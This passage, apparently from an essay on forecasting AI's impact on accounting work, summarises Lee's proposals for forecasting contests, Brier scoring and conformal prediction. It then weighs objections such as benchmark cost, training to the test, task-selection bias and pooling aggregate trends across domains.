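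### Labour forecasting as a machine-learning problem

Each of these steps has been done somewhere, but hardly anyone has combined them for a single occupation. In *Position*, Yong Suk Lee (2026) argues that machine-learning researchers should treat predicting AI's effect on work as one of their core problems. Lee observes that the field already studies the difficulties involved, such as prediction when the process that produces the data keeps changing.

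He distinguishes between what AI can do, what people use it for, and changes in workflows, wages and employment. He wants researchers to state which of these they are predicting and over what period. He also wants accountants and other practitioners to lead the design of benchmarks for their own occupations. These benchmarks should test whole workflows instead of isolated tasks, and the scores should cover cost and the supervision needed as well as completion. Where no single measure of AI use is reliable, he would combine surveys, job adverts and usage records and check them against one another.

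His most concrete proposal is a series of public contests in which teams forecast the same outcomes from the same data. The organisers would use a scoring rule that penalises confident errors, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For an event that didn't happen, a 90% forecast would score 0.81 and a 60% forecast would score 0.36, where lower is better. Employment data take years to arrive, but contests on accounting test scores could resolve every few months and would soon build the track record the field lacks.

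Lee also recommends conformal prediction, which sets the width of a forecast's range from the size of past errors. If nine of ten earlier forecasts missed by less than two doublings, the next range is two doublings either way. The basic version assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. The eight errors Malo and colleagues found all went in the same direction, a sign that the process had changed. Lee points to variants designed for such changes.

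One of his warnings applies to the gap between tests and work. Companies adopt AI where they expect it to benefit them, so results from early users may not hold for everyone else. A firm that volunteers to pilot an accounting agent probably has tidier ledgers than most, so the gap measured there would understate the gap at an average company.

Some economists would object that markets will sort out the use of AI without forecasts. Lee replies that firms and workers already act on forecasts, and that the alternative to careful forecasts is sensational ones. Some would also object that the subject belongs to economics. He answers that economic methods explain variation within existing conditions well but struggle when the set of tasks is changing, though he concedes that machine learning has trouble extrapolating too. The paper sets out an agenda and reports no forecasts, so it is still unknown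 whether these methods would forecast progress in a given profession better than a straight-line extrapolation.

### Objections, and when the plain trend is enough

The most obvious objection is cost. Benchek and colleagues needed 42 accounting experts to build their test. In the runs with a $50 limit, Claude Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per task, so running all 160 tasks eight times would cost about $41,000 for one model. A company that wants a forecast for its own close can spend far less, since its past closes contain the questions and the answers.

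Another problem is that developers train on whatever people measure. Sarma and colleagues recommend hidden tests with regularly refreshed questions. Mercor (2026) keeps its 160 accounting tasks secret for this reason and has published only a sample of ten. Secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still buy thousands of similar tasks to train on. The higher scores are real progress if this training makes models better at accounting, but if it only teaches them the style of the test, the gap between their scores and their performance at work grows. That is a reason to measure the gap again with each new generation of models.

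How researchers select tasks can also distort a trend. Benchek and colleagues chose their test companies partly because three earlier models had scored low on the tasks. Some of those low scores must have been due to bad luck or quirks of the three models. Later models would therefore do better on the same tasks even if they were no better at accounting, and a trend line from the three models to their successors would be too steep.

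Sudden changes of rate are the hardest problem because no method that learns from past rates can foresee them. Kwa and colleagues warned in 2025 that real forecasts would have larger errors than their extrapolation. They expected the trend to speed up as developers trained models to act as agents and automated AI research, though limits on computing power could slow it. Partial pooling helps once a change has begun. If reasoning models speed up progress in every domain, the domains with plenty of data quickly raise the average rate $\mu$, and the forecast for accounting rises with it before accounting has new data. For this to work, the forecaster has to re-estimate the average after each major release.

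Under the same formula, accounting's own data get more than half of the weight only when the standard error of their rate is smaller than the spread between domains. Otherwise, the aggregate trend gets at least half. Suppose a forecaster measures accounting horizons twice, each time with a standard error of one doubling, and the spread between domains is one doubling a year. If the measurements are a year apart, the standard error of the rate is 1.4 doublings a year, and accounting's own data get a third of the weight. If they are two years apart, the share is two thirds, and at three years it is about four fifths.

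For a profession with no test, or with a test less than about a year and a half old, the aggregate trend is the best available guide to how fast AI will improve at its skills, with a range as wide as the differences between domains. The trend is also a good guide for the parts of a job that resemble the tasks it is based on. For example, matching a ledger to a bank statement is close to a programming exercise with a checkable answer, so a separate accounting trend would add little to the forecast.
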